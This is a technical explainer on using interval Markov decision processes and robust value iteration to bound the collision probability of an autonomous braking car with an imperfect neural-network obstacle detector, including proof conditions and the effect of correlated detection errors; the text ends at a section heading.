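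### Limits at zero and one

Enlargement can push an interval past 0 or 1. If the simulated detector found the obstacle in 190 of 200 trials between 0 and 10 m, the 99.5% interval is 0.890 to 0.983, and enlarging it by 0.047 at each end raises the upper limit to 1.03. Cutting this limit to 1 is harmless because no probability is greater than 1. The detection rate then lies between 0.84 and 1, and the miss rate between 0 and 0.16.

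The lower limit of 0 for the miss rate causes a different problem, because Cleaveland and colleagues define an IMDP so that each transition either has a lower limit above 0 or is impossible, with the interval [0, 0]. They explain that the model-checking algorithms they use require this condition. The condition fixes which transitions exist, so the model has the same graph whatever probabilities the adversary picks. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definition for models of physical motion, although its own formula gives a lower limit of 0 when no sample supports a transition.

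Replacing such an interval with [0, 0] would again wrongly treat unseen errors as impossible. The usual solution is to raise the lower limit to a small positive number ε, as PRISM's *Autonomous drone* tutorial does with ε = 0.0001. The model is then no longer strictly conservative, because the true rate could be below ε.

In the braking problem, the effect depends on which limit the engineer raises. Raising the lower limit for misses does not affect the minimum safety probability if a miss is never better for the car than a detection, because the adversary already makes misses as likely as possible. Raising the lower limit for detections prevents the adversary from choosing a detector that never works, which can make the minimum slightly too high. Each step shifts a probability of at most ε, so the error is at most T × ε, where T is the maximum number of steps before the car stops or collides.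 If T is 100, ε = 0.0001 allows an error of up to 0.01, too large for a requirement of one failure in 1,000 approaches. With ε = 10⁻⁹, the error is at most 10⁻⁷, and subtracting this amount from the computed minimum makes the bound conservative again.

If a system can keep trying forever, raising a lower limit from 0 to ε can change the result of the analysis, however small ε is. *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (Sproston, 2018) studies a model in which the system either moves to a target state or stays where it is and tries again. If the probability of moving can be 0, the minimum probability of ever reaching the target is also 0. But if it is at least ε on every attempt, the system eventually reaches the target with probability 1. A robot that waits until its camera reports an open door has this structure, so raising the limit would make the model treat the robot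 as certain to move even if it might wait forever.

Some solvers avoid the problem by accepting lower limits of 0. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents a solver whose definition allows any lower limit from 0 to 1. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) also handles models in which transitions can disappear. For some questions with no limit on the number of steps, however, only its slower method guarantees how close the result is to the right answer.

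## How does a model checker turn intervals into a bound on failure?

A model checker works backwards from the collision. It gives the value 1 to every state in which the car is already too close to the obstacle, then calculates the probability of a collision one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on. Wherever the model has an interval, the model checker uses the probabilities that make a collision most likely. The result is an upper bound on the collision probability, and 1 minus this bound is the minimum safety probability. A second calculation, with the probabilities that make a collision least likely, gives the lower bound on the collision probability.

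### Intervals in the composed model

The calculation needs an interval for every transition. If the detection probability lies in [l, u], the probability of a miss lies in [1 − u, 1 − l], because the two add up to 1.

Composition multiplies both ends of the perception interval by the probability of the move in the controller-and-dynamics part, which is always 1 in the braking model of Cleaveland and colleagues. But an engineer might know something about the road, for example that the tires grip well on 80% of stops and badly on 20%. With a detection interval of 0.7 to 0.9, the composed model then has three transitions:

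- detection and good grip, 0.8 × [0.7, 0.9] = [0.56, 0.72]
- detection and bad grip, 0.2 × [0.7, 0.9] = [0.14, 0.18]
- a miss, [0.1, 0.3]

These intervals allow slightly more combinations of probabilities than the engineer intended. For instance, the adversary can choose 0.56, 0.18 and 0.26, which raises the share of stops with bad grip from 20% to 24%. The bound is still conservative, because every intended combination is still allowed, but it is a little looser. Modelling the detection and the stop as two successive steps avoids the problem, because the second step then has exact probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

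### Robust value iteration

Let Vₖ(s) be the maximum probability that the car collides within k steps of state s. With no steps left, V₀(s) is 1 if s is a collision state and 0 otherwise. Collision states keep the value 1 in every later round. For all other states,

Vₖ(s) = max over a, max over p in Γ(s, a), of Σ p(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Here a is an action open to the scheduler, and Γ(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that lie within the intervals for that action. The sum weights the previous round's value for each possible next state s′ by the probability of going there. Replacing both maxima with minima gives the lower bound. This procedure is called robust value iteration.

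Both choices must minimize the probability of safety, because the controller is already fixed and the scheduler represents only the details that the bins leave out. In the earlier example with 10 m bins, a scheduler that maximized safety would always take the second chance, and the computed minimum safety probability would be 1 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.955 instead of 0.70.

The names of the settings can also mislead. In *IntervalMDP.jl*, "pessimistic" means the adversary minimizes the probability of reaching the chosen states. This is cautious if those states are a destination, but if they are collisions, it gives the most favourable answer. The cautious settings for collisions are "optimistic" for the adversary and "maximize" for the scheduler.

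### Finding the worst probabilities

Γ(s, a) usually contains infinitely many distributions, but the model checker can find the worst one by sorting the next states by value. To maximize the sum, it first gives every next state its lower limit. It then adds the remaining probability to the state with the highest value until that state reaches its upper limit, continues with the next highest, and stops when the total is 1. To minimize the sum, it starts from the lowest value instead.

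Suppose three next states have the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Their lower limits add up to 0.6, so there is 0.4 left to distribute:

| Value of next state | Interval | Probabilities for the maximum | Probabilities for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.80 | 0.45 |

For the maximum, the state with value 1 can take all of the remaining 0.4 probability. For the minimum, the state with value 0 takes 0.3 before it reaches its limit, and the last 0.1 goes to the state with value 0.5.

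The procedure works because moving a small probability e from a state with value v to a state with value w changes the sum by e × (w − v). Such a move increases the sum whenever the higher-valued state is below its maximum probability and the lower-valued state is above its minimum. When no such move is left, the sum is as large as it can be. Sen and colleagues prove this and show that at most one probability ends up strictly between its limits. Distributions of this kind are the corners of Γ(s, a), and with n next states there can be on the order of n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them. For 20 next states that is about 10 million, so sorting is far quicker than trying every corner.

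For a detector with two outputs, the procedure picks one end of the interval. TaxiNet has three outputs, so the procedure takes more steps. When the aircraft is heading right, the worst report is "left", because the controller then turns the aircraft further right. Suppose that "straight" is the next worst and "right" is the best. The lower limits from the previous section are 8.9% for "left", 34.7% for "straight" and 48.4% for "right", which leaves 8.0% to distribute. Raising "left" to its upper limit of 12.8% uses 3.9%. The other 4.1% goes to "straight", which rises to 38.8%, and "right" stays at 48.4%.

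The total never exceeds 100%, so it doesn't matter whether the engineer has first narrowed the intervals as in the previous section. Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues (2018) note in *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes* that this narrowing leaves the set of distributions unchanged.

### Two chances to see the obstacle

Consider a car that gets two looks at an obstacle. At each look, the detector finds the obstacle with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the car stops safely if it does. If both looks miss, the car collides. The miss interval is 0.2 to 0.4, and robust value iteration needs two rounds:

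| Steps allowed | Maximum from second look | Maximum from first look | Minimum from second look | Minimum from first look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

After one round, only the second look has a nonzero value, because a car at the first look cannot collide within one step. In the next round, the maximum for the first look is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.16, and the minimum is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.04. Further rounds do not change these values. The collision probability therefore lies between 0.04 and 0.16, and the safety probability between 0.84 and 0.96.

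### One unknown rate, or a new choice at every step?

In the two-look example, the adversary maximizes the probability of failure by choosing a miss rate of 0.4 both times. The maximum would be the same if it had to use the same rate at both looks. But some events require the detector to miss at one look and detect at the next. Suppose another car is following closely. If the detector misses the obstacle at the first look and finds it at the second, the car brakes late and hard, and the car behind may run into it. An engineer might therefore want to compute the maximum probability of "miss, then detect".

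If the detection rate is a single unknown number p between 0.6 and 0.8, the probability of a miss followed by a detection is (1 − p) × p. It ranges from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at p = 0.8 to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 at p = 0.6. If the adversary can choose a new rate at the second look, the maximum rises to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, with a detection rate of 0.6 at the first look and 0.8 at the second. The minimum falls to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, with the rates reversed.

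Sen and colleagues distinguish these two readings, and the free choice is their IMDP reading. They show that the two can give different results for requirements that contain at least two statements about probability. Take the requirement "the detection rate is at least 0.7, or the miss rate is at least 0.3". Every fixed detection rate from 0.6 to 0.8 satisfies it, since a detection rate below 0.7 means a miss rate above 0.3. Under the IMDP reading, each statement counts as true only if it holds for every choice the adversary could make. A detection rate of 0.6 violates the first statement and a rate of 0.8 violates the second, so the requirement fails.

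Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that, for the probability of reaching a given set of states, the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice when the model returns to the same state. This is compatible with the gap between 0.24 and 0.32 because the model has to record whether a miss has happened to recognize "miss, then detect". "No miss yet" and "one miss so far" are therefore different states. The adversary makes one choice in each, and the two choices can differ.

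The same thing happens in the composed braking model. Its states are pairs, so a single perception bin appears in many of them, for instance once for each range of speeds. The adversary can choose a different detection rate in each pair, even if the detector has only one rate for the whole bin.

For perception, this freedom is usually appropriate. The simulated detector in the previous section finds the obstacle 38% of the time at 40 m and 62% of the time at 30 m, two distances in the same bin. A car that takes two pictures while crossing the bin can therefore face two different rates, which a model with one fixed rate would exclude. The IMDP reading covers both constant and changing rates, though its bound can be looser. Neither reading covers a detector whose first miss makes a second miss more likely than the interval allows, which lasting sun glare could cause.

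### How hard is the calculation?

Sen and colleagues studied how hard it is to check requirements in PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the probability of a collision is at most 0.01". When the rates are fixed but unknown, the problem is NP-hard and co-NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast on every model. The problem is hard because the same unknown rate must be used in several places, which leads to equations that multiply unknowns together.

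The IMDP reading is easier to check because the model checker can handle each state separately. Sen and colleagues replaced the intervals with a list of all the corner distributions, which turns the model into an ordinary MDP but can make it exponentially larger. They showed that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the original model, but did not find a polynomial-time algorithm. Puggelli and colleagues published one in 2013. Robust value iteration can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, although Meggendorfer and colleagues note that it typically needs far fewer.

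Policy iteration is an alternative method. It starts with an arbitrary choice of action and probabilities in every state and calculates the resulting values exactly by solving a system of linear equations. It then improves the choices with a sorting step like the one above, and repeats until the choices stop changing. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* that the number of arithmetic operations grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have.

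Their theorem requires all the intervals for one action to extend equally far on either side of a central estimate. A detector with two outputs meets this condition because its detection and miss intervals have the same width. But the theorem also requires a fixed discount factor below 1, which makes later events count for less. With a factor of 0.95, a collision at step 50 counts only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08 times as much as an immediate one. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to an ordinary collision probability, in which every collision counts fully.

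### When can the model checker stop?

Cleaveland and colleagues point out that the braking car always stops or collides within some maximum number of steps, so an engineer can stop the computation after that many rounds. The binned model may contain longer runs, because a slow car can stay in one bin for several steps. Leaving these out keeps the bound conservative because the real car has no such runs.

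For other systems, which have no fixed limit, the values Vₖ keep rising towards the true maximum. Wu and Koutsoukos prove in *Probabilistic Verification of Uncertain Systems Using Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* that the values converge to this maximum when they start from 0. With a discount factor, each round would shrink the remaining error by a known proportion, so the solver could calculate how many rounds it needs. They explain that this argument fails without discounting.

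A solver that stops too soon reports a maximum collision probability that is too low, which makes the system look safer than it is. PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl stop when the values hardly change from one round to the next. Meggendorfer and colleagues warn that this rule usually works but guarantees nothing, because the values can hardly change while they are still far from the answer.

Suppose a warehouse robot collides in each step with probability at most 10⁻⁷, finishes its job with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise carries on. In the worst case, it is as likely to collide as to finish, so the maximum collision probability is 0.5. The first round of value iteration gives V₁ = 10⁻⁷. A solver that stops when values change by less than 10⁻⁶ would report this value instead of 0.5.

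Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid this by calculating a second sequence of values, Uₖ, that starts too high and comes down. In the robot example, U₀ is 1 while the robot is still working and 0 once it has finished. The same recursion updates Uₖ in each round, and the true answer always lies between Vₖ and Uₖ. The solver stops when the gap between them is small enough, which takes about 69 million rounds for the robot at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. An engineer who can't wait that long can stop at any time and use the latest Uₖ, because every Uₖ is a valid upper bound on the collision probability.

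The upper sequence can fail to converge to the true value if the model contains a loop in which the scheduler can stay forever. For example, suppose the robot can either wait at a crossing or go, and going leads to a collision with probability at most 0.1. The maximum collision probability is then 0.1. But waiting leads back to the same state, whose upper value starts at 1, so the maximum over the two actions stays at 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues merge all the states of such a loop into one and delete the actions that stay inside it. This leaves only the action "go", and the upper value drops to 0.1.

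The merging step requires every possible transition to have a lower limit above 0. Otherwise, the adversary could set the probability of leaving a loop to 0. The program often saves time by guessing an upper bound and checking it. A guess is valid if another round of the recursion doesn't raise it in any state.

### Solvers and their speed

PRISM and Storm are the best-known general model checkers for this kind of problem. Cleaveland and colleagues used PRISM 4.8.1, which handles IMDPs directly. Storm also supports IMDPs, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a tutorial that builds models in Python. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) used Storm 1.13.0 for its experiments on ordinary Markov chains.

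Until recently, moving a model from one tool to another meant rewriting it or using slow text files designed for a single tool. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared binary file format that covers interval models. PRISM 4.10 and Storm 1.12 can both read and write it, so an engineer can solve the same IMDP with both and compare the answers.

At the AAAI conference in 2025, Meggendorfer and colleagues compared their solver with PRISM on four standard models to which they had added intervals. Their solver computed both an upper and a lower sequence until they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, while PRISM computed only one:

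| Model | States | Actions | Solver with guaranteed bounds | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 92,144 | 78 s | 111 s |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 90,000 | 52 s | 25 s |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 82,944 | 60 s | 68 s |
| brp | 217,155 | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

The solver with guarantees took at most about twice as long as the one without, and on two models it was faster. The two programs also agreed on the answers, so PRISM's stopping rule caused no errors here. IntervalMDP.jl ran out of memory while loading each of these models. Meggendorfer and colleagues suspect this is because it lists every transition explicitly, and they caution against drawing conclusions from the failure, since the tool has a different purpose.

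IntervalMDP.jl is designed to solve models with very many transitions on a graphics card, which can process many states at once. The largest model in its 2024 tests had only 42,634 states but 48 million transitions. For 200 rounds on this model, PRISM took 1,235 seconds, while IntervalMDP.jl took 372 seconds on an ordinary processor and 30 seconds on a graphics card. On models with fewer than about 25,000 transitions, the graphics card didn't help, because setting up the calculation took more time than the card saved.

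Braking models are small by comparison. With 200 distance bins, 100 speed bins, two detector outputs and four possible next bins for each output, a model would have 160,000 transitions. At the speed PRISM reached in that test, 100 rounds would take about two seconds. A shortage of labelled images is therefore likely to limit the number of perception bins long before computing time does.

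## What must be true for the bound to hold for the real system?

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the real safety probability lies between the two values that the model checker computes:

P_min(model satisfies ψ) ≤ P(real system satisfies ψ) ≤ P_max(model satisfies ψ)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − α_MC over the random data set, where α_MC is the error level for the whole model. The theorem explicitly requires that the controller-and-dynamics part be conservative and that each bin's enlargement δₛ be at least the difference between the highest and lowest true detection rates in that bin. The proof also implicitly assumes that the labelled images are independent trials and that the detection rate depends only on the car's current state.

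### The proof

The proof starts with a single bin. Let a be the average detection rate in the bin, and let p_low and p_high be the lowest and highest true rates in it. The Clopper-Pearson interval [L, U] contains a with probability at least 1 − α_MC/|S|, where |S| is the number of bins. When it does,

p_low ≥ p_high − δₛ ≥ a − δₛ ≥ L − δₛ

The first inequality is the condition on the enlargement. The second holds because an average cannot exceed the highest value, and the third because L is at most a. The same argument in the other direction gives p_high ≤ U + δₛ, so the enlarged interval contains the true rate at every point in the bin.

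In one step of the real system from a state x, the network detects the obstacle with probability P(x). The car moves to x₁ if the network detects the obstacle and to x₀ otherwise. The model's interval contains P(x), so the adversary can pick this value. The controller-and-dynamics part lists the bins that contain x₁ and x₀, so the scheduler can pick those bins. The model can therefore match any single step of the real system.

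Cleaveland and colleagues' written proof goes straight from single steps to the final probability, but an induction fills the gap. Let Rₖ(x) be the real probability of staying safe for k steps from x, and let Wₖ(s) be the model's minimum for the bin s that contains x. With no steps left, both are 1 in safe states and 0 in unsafe ones, provided that no bin is partly safe and partly unsafe. If the model's minimum is no higher than the real probability for k − 1 steps, then for k steps

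Rₖ(x) = P(x) · Rₖ₋₁(x₁) + (1 − P(x)) · Rₖ₋₁(x₀)

≥ P(x) · Wₖ₋₁(s₁) + (1 − P(x)) · Wₖ₋₁(s₀) ≥ Wₖ(s)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the bins that contain x₁ and x₀. The last inequality holds because Wₖ(s) is the minimum over all choices available to the scheduler and the adversary, and the real step is one of those choices. The upper bound follows in the same way.

Finally, all the intervals have to be correct at once. The division of the error level among the bins ensures this, because by the union bound

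P(every interval is correct) ≥ 1 − |S| × α_MC/|S| = 1 − α_MC

The last printed line of the proof wrongly adds up the bins' probabilities of being correct and gives 1 − α_MC as an upper limit on the sum. With ten bins and α_MC = 0.05, the sum would be 9.95, which is not a probability. The main text has the correct version, so the error does not affect the theorem.

### A probability about a probability

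Suppose α_MC is 0.05 and the model checker computes a minimum safety probability of 0.84. Then, with 95% confidence over the data, the car stays safe on at least 84% of approaches. The 95% confidence means that if 100 teams each collected their own data on the same car, on average at least 95 of them would compute a valid bound. The theorem doesn't limit how wrong the other teams' bounds could be. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the intervals they computed with FACT as "probabilistic guarantees about the validity of our probabilistic safety proofs".

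The confidence level applies to one analysis that the engineer chose before seeing the data. If an engineer tries five bin widths at α_MC = 0.05 and reports the highest minimum, the chance of an invalid bound could be as high as 25%. Running each analysis at an error level of 0.01 keeps that chance to at most 5%. Alternatively, the engineer can choose the bin width with one part of the data and compute the intervals from the rest. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) study car detectors that use lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. They use separate data for choosing a detector's settings and for testing them, and they note that a safety argument that relies on several test results must divide the error level among them.

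### Is the enlargement large enough?

Cleaveland and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the enlargement is large enough. They report that their case studies "largely upheld" this assumption and leave the theory for future work.

They take the assumption to mean that the true rates follow some curve of the surrogate's type, such as a logistic curve. Strictly, this is not enough, because the fitted curve may be slightly too flat. The simulated detector's rate changes by 0.245 between 30 and 40 m. If the fit gives a slope parameter of 0.098 instead of the true 0.1, the enlargement is only 0.240. An error this small is usually harmless, because adding the full δₛ on both sides leaves a margin when the average is near the middle.

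A sudden change inside a bin is more serious. Suppose a network detects 90% of obstacles between 30 and 37 m but only 20% between 37 and 40 m, perhaps because more distant obstacles cover too few pixels. With images spread evenly over the bin, the average rate is 69%. If the fitted curve falls by 20 percentage points across the bin, the enlarged interval from 1,000 images is about 45% to 93%, which does not contain the 20% rate beyond 37 m.

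Narrower bins would reveal this drop, but the data only provide an average for each bin, so a sharper drop could be hidden inside a narrower bin. Proving that an enlargement is large enough therefore requires knowledge from outside the data. If an engineer could justify a limit on how fast the rate changes with distance, that limit times the bin's width would be a valid enlargement. The simulated detector's rate never changes by more than 0.025 per metre, so an enlargement of 0.25 would be enough for any 10 m bin.

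### Does the model's state contain everything that matters?

The controller-and-dynamics part must list every bin the real car could reach. Cleaveland and colleagues use simple equations in which the car's speed falls by exactly the commanded braking times the step length, and they treat the system's response delay as negligible. On a wet road, a car might brake at 5 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², and its stopping distance from 20 m/s would rise from 25 m to 40 m. A model built for dry roads doesn't list the bins this car passes through. To cover both roads, the engineer has to list the next bins for every deceleration from 5 to 8 m/s², which gives the scheduler more freedom and loosens the bound.

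If the controller remembers earlier reports, the model's state must also include that memory. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that in highway following, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision when the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average. A model that records only distance, speed and the current report would miss this delay.

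The proof also assumes a single detection rate P(x) for each state x, but the rate could depend on many things besides distance. Images are blurrier when the car is moving fast, and hard braking tilts the camera towards the road. Cleaveland and colleagues collected their simulator images at a constant 6 m/s and used them for a car that starts at 20 m/s and brakes, so their rates apply only if speed and braking don't affect how often the network detects the obstacle.

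Some influences are harmless to leave out. If camera noise varies at random from one image to the next, and varies the same way in the data and in operation, the measured rate already includes its effect. Leaving out a low sun or an unusually coloured obstacle may invalidate the bound, because either can affect every image in an approach.

### Errors that persist from one image to the next

In the earlier example of a car that gets two looks at an obstacle, the miss rate lies between 0.2 and 0.4 at each look, and the computed collision probability lies between 0.04 and 0.16. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.3 at both looks, but the second look always gives the same result as the first. The car then collides whenever the first look misses, so the collision probability is 0.3, almost twice the computed maximum.

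The probability of two misses is the miss rate at the first look times the miss rate at the second look *given that the first look missed*. The second look's miss rate is 0.3 over all approaches, which is inside the interval, but it is 1 after a first miss. The model never allows a rate above 0.4, so its maximum probability of two misses is too low.

Errors do not have to repeat every time for the bound to fail. Let r be the correlation between the two looks, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. If both looks have a miss rate of q, the probability of two misses is q² + r · q(1 − q). For q = 0.3:

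| Correlation r | Miss rate after a first miss | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

The bound fails once r exceeds one third, and the error can be far larger with more looks. For ten looks, the computed maximum is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, but if all ten always agree, the collision probability is still 0.3. An engineer could therefore make a car appear much safer by modelling a camera with a higher frame rate, even if the extra images almost always repeat the previous result.

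Detectors tend to repeat their errors. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call detections at nearby times "highly correlated" and argue that a detector will make consistent errors when the same object appears in almost identical surroundings. In one recording, a lidar detector missed a car for three steps in a row, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. A tracker that treated misses as independent, with a 5% miss rate, would have given the car an 11% chance of still being there. With a model of persistent misses, the figure was 87.5%.

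But a miss does not always repeat. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that image detectors often find an object in one frame and lose it in the next, even when little has moved. The true correlation probably lies between 0 and 1 and varies with the detector, the frame rate and the cause of the error. Motro and Ghosh give no measured value of r, and Patel and Jung leave measuring the dependence between frames for future work. Without a measurement, we have no basis for assuming that r is small enough for the computed bound to hold.

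Wrongly assuming that misses are independent can greatly understate the risk of failure, even in systems designed to tolerate single misses. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies an aircraft system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs. The system takes 12 images of a sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. It is allowed to fail to confirm a sign at most 2 times in 10,000. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the failure probability is about 0.5 in 10,000, well within the limit. But if all 12 images give the same result, the system fails 10% of the time, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated. He uses the independent model only to set requirements and says engineers must verify the system with data that are not independent.

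### When is the bound valid despite persistent errors?

The induction still works if we replace the current state with the whole history of the run, provided that after every possible history, the probability that the network detects the obstacle in the next image lies in the current bin's interval. Detections need not be independent, so a miss may make another miss more likely as long as the detection probability stays in that interval. In the table above, the condition holds up to a correlation of about 0.14. Between 0.14 and 0.33, the bound happens to hold even though the condition fails.

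Conditions like this one often go unstated. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems. Only 8.5% of their labels for these assumptions concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8% for modelling. They found that many papers seem to assume accurate sensing without saying so, even when their safety results depend on it. Ruchkin also co-authored the theorem above.

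Adding memory to the state is one way to meet the condition. The perception part can record the network's last output and use separate intervals for images that follow a miss and images that follow a detection. Suppose the network missed on the second look in all 300 test approaches in which it missed on the first. The 95% interval for the miss rate after a miss is then 0.988 to 1. With a miss rate of 0.2 to 0.4 at the first look, the collision probability lies between 0.198 and 0.4, a range that contains the true value of 0.3.

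Adding memory requires more data, because each bin needs two intervals and misses may be rare. The images must also be in sequence, with the same time between them as in operation, whereas the original method requires only an unordered list of state-output pairs.

Including only the last output in the model's state may not be enough either. Suppose the network never detects 20% of obstacles and misses each of the others in 12.5% of images, independently. The overall miss rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. After one miss, the chance of another is 71%, because the obstacle is now more likely to be one that the network never detects. After two misses, the chance of a third is 95%. A model whose state includes only the last output would use the same interval in both cases.

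For this detector, adding the cause of the misses to the state is better. Motro and Ghosh do something similar in their tracker by giving each object a hidden property, "detectable" or "not detectable", that can change over time. In a braking model, the obstacle could be hard or easy to detect for the whole approach. If the model also contains the 20% frequency of hard obstacles, the probability of missing twice is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.21, which is correct. The engineer would need labelled data to find out which obstacles are hard and how common they are. If the scheduler could choose the kind of obstacle, it would always pick a hard one, and the maximum collision probability would be 1.

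Another bound requires no assumption about persistence. A collision requires a miss at both looks, so it cannot be more likely than a miss at the second look. The maximum collision probability is therefore 0.4 instead of 0.16. This bound holds for any correlation between the misses, but it doesn't account for any benefit from the car having more than one look.

Another approach is to limit the pattern of errors directly. Li and colleagues describe a safety proof by Yang that assumes at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. This allows runs of errors but limits their length, which is often what matters for safety. In the scenario used by *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after 9 misses in a row, and 5 more lead to a crash. The limit is hard to justify for a black box, since a network that has never missed 14 times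 in a row in testing might still do so on the road.

### Correlated images make the intervals too narrow

Correlation causes a separate problem when engineers estimate the error rates. The Clopper-Pearson interval assumes that the n images in a bin are independent. If many of them come from the same drive, they contain less information than n independent images, and the interval is too narrow. This problem would exist even if the car took only one picture before deciding whether to brake.

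Suppose each drive contributes m images to a bin, the true detection rate is p, and any two images from the same drive have correlation r. Each image has a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of images adds r · p(1 − p). The variance of the number of detections in one drive is therefore

m · p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) · r · p(1 − p) = m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the images were independent, the variance would be m · p(1 − p). The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is called the design effect. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would estimate the rate equally well.

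Cleaveland and colleagues' data set contains 181,000 images from 500 simulated drives, each starting about 210 m from the obstacle. That is 362 images per drive, or about 9 in each 5 m bin. A bin therefore holds about 4,500 images, but their value depends on r:

| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent independent images | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,500 | 95% |
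| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2,500 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 900 | 62% |
| 1 | 9 | 500 | 49% |

The union bound cannot correct for this. If r is 0.5, each of the 99.5% intervals in a ten-bin model contains the average rate only about 79% of the time, so on average about two of the ten would miss it. The enlargement may be wide enough to offset the error, but the proof already uses it to account for changes in the rate within the bin.

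A simple solution is to pick one image at random from each drive in each bin. If the drives are independent, this gives 500 independent trials per bin, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is valid again. At a detection rate of 0.5, the 99.5% interval is about ±0.06, compared with ±0.02 if the engineer treats all 4,500 images as independent. The same drives appear in every bin, but the union bound does not require the bins to be independent.

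Patel and Jung ran 240 tests of whether lidar detectors kept their share of false detections below a limit when conditions such as distance or weather changed. When they counted each frame as independent, 168 tests gave a definite answer, but only 5 did when they counted each recorded sequence as one unit. One of their two data sets has 6,019 frames but only 150 sequences. That is too few sequences to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, which takes at least 299 independent units even if none contains an error.

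*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) recommends computing intervals for miss rates over blocks of time and reporting how many dangerous events the system missed altogether. The second figure is useful because it treats a long run of misses as one missed event.

Even whole drives may not be independent. Patel and Jung point out that several sequences in their data come from one continuous recording, with the same vehicle, day and weather. In Cleaveland and colleagues' simulator, all 500 drives approached the same red Toyota Prius. The drives may be 500 separate trials of how well the network detects that car, but they are only one example for a claim about parked cars in general.

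## Do the bounds contain the true failure rate in experiments?

In two experiments on the braking car, Cleaveland and colleagues' bounds contained the car's measured safety probability at every bin width they tried. One experiment used the simulated detector, whose true rates are known, and the other used a neural network in a driving simulator. Simpler ways of modelling the detector failed at some or all bin widths.

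### The controller

Both experiments use the braking controller and the 5 m limit described earlier. The controller calculates two quantities from the distance d and the speed v:

- Time to collision = d / v
- Warning index = (d − v²/(2a)) / (v × 2 s)

Here a is the car's maximum deceleration, so v²/(2a) is its stopping distance. The 2 s is an average driver's reaction time. A warning index of 1 means the driver could take two seconds to react and still stop at the obstacle, while 0 means the driver would have to brake immediately.

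For example, a car 50 m away at 20 m/s has a time to collision of 2.5 s. If it can brake at 8 m/s², its stopping distance is 25 m and its warning index is (50 − 25)/40 = 0.625. If it reaches 30 m without braking, the two values fall to 1.5 s and 0.125. After a detection, the controller brakes lightly if one value has fallen to its threshold and fully if both have.

Because each miss releases the brakes, one detection is not enough to stop the car. This can make the safety probability very sensitive to the detection rate. Suppose a car stops in time only if the network detects the obstacle in at least 25 of 40 images, and the images are independent. The probability that the car is safe is then about 44% with a detection rate of 0.60 and about 70% with a rate of 0.65.

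### Five models of the detector

Cleaveland and colleagues built the perception part of the model in five ways:

- The full method uses a Clopper-Pearson interval for each bin and enlarges it.
- Another version uses the same intervals without the enlargement.
- The point-estimate model uses the measured frequency in each bin, as earlier work did.
- The regression model takes its range for each bin from the confidence band of the fitted logistic curve.
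- The reference model uses the true detection rates, which are available only for the simulated detector.

They combined each perception part with the same kind of controller-and-dynamics part and used PRISM 4.8.1 to compute the minimum and maximum safety probabilities. Even the point-estimate model gives a range, because the scheduler still chooses among the bins the car could reach next.

### When the true rates are known

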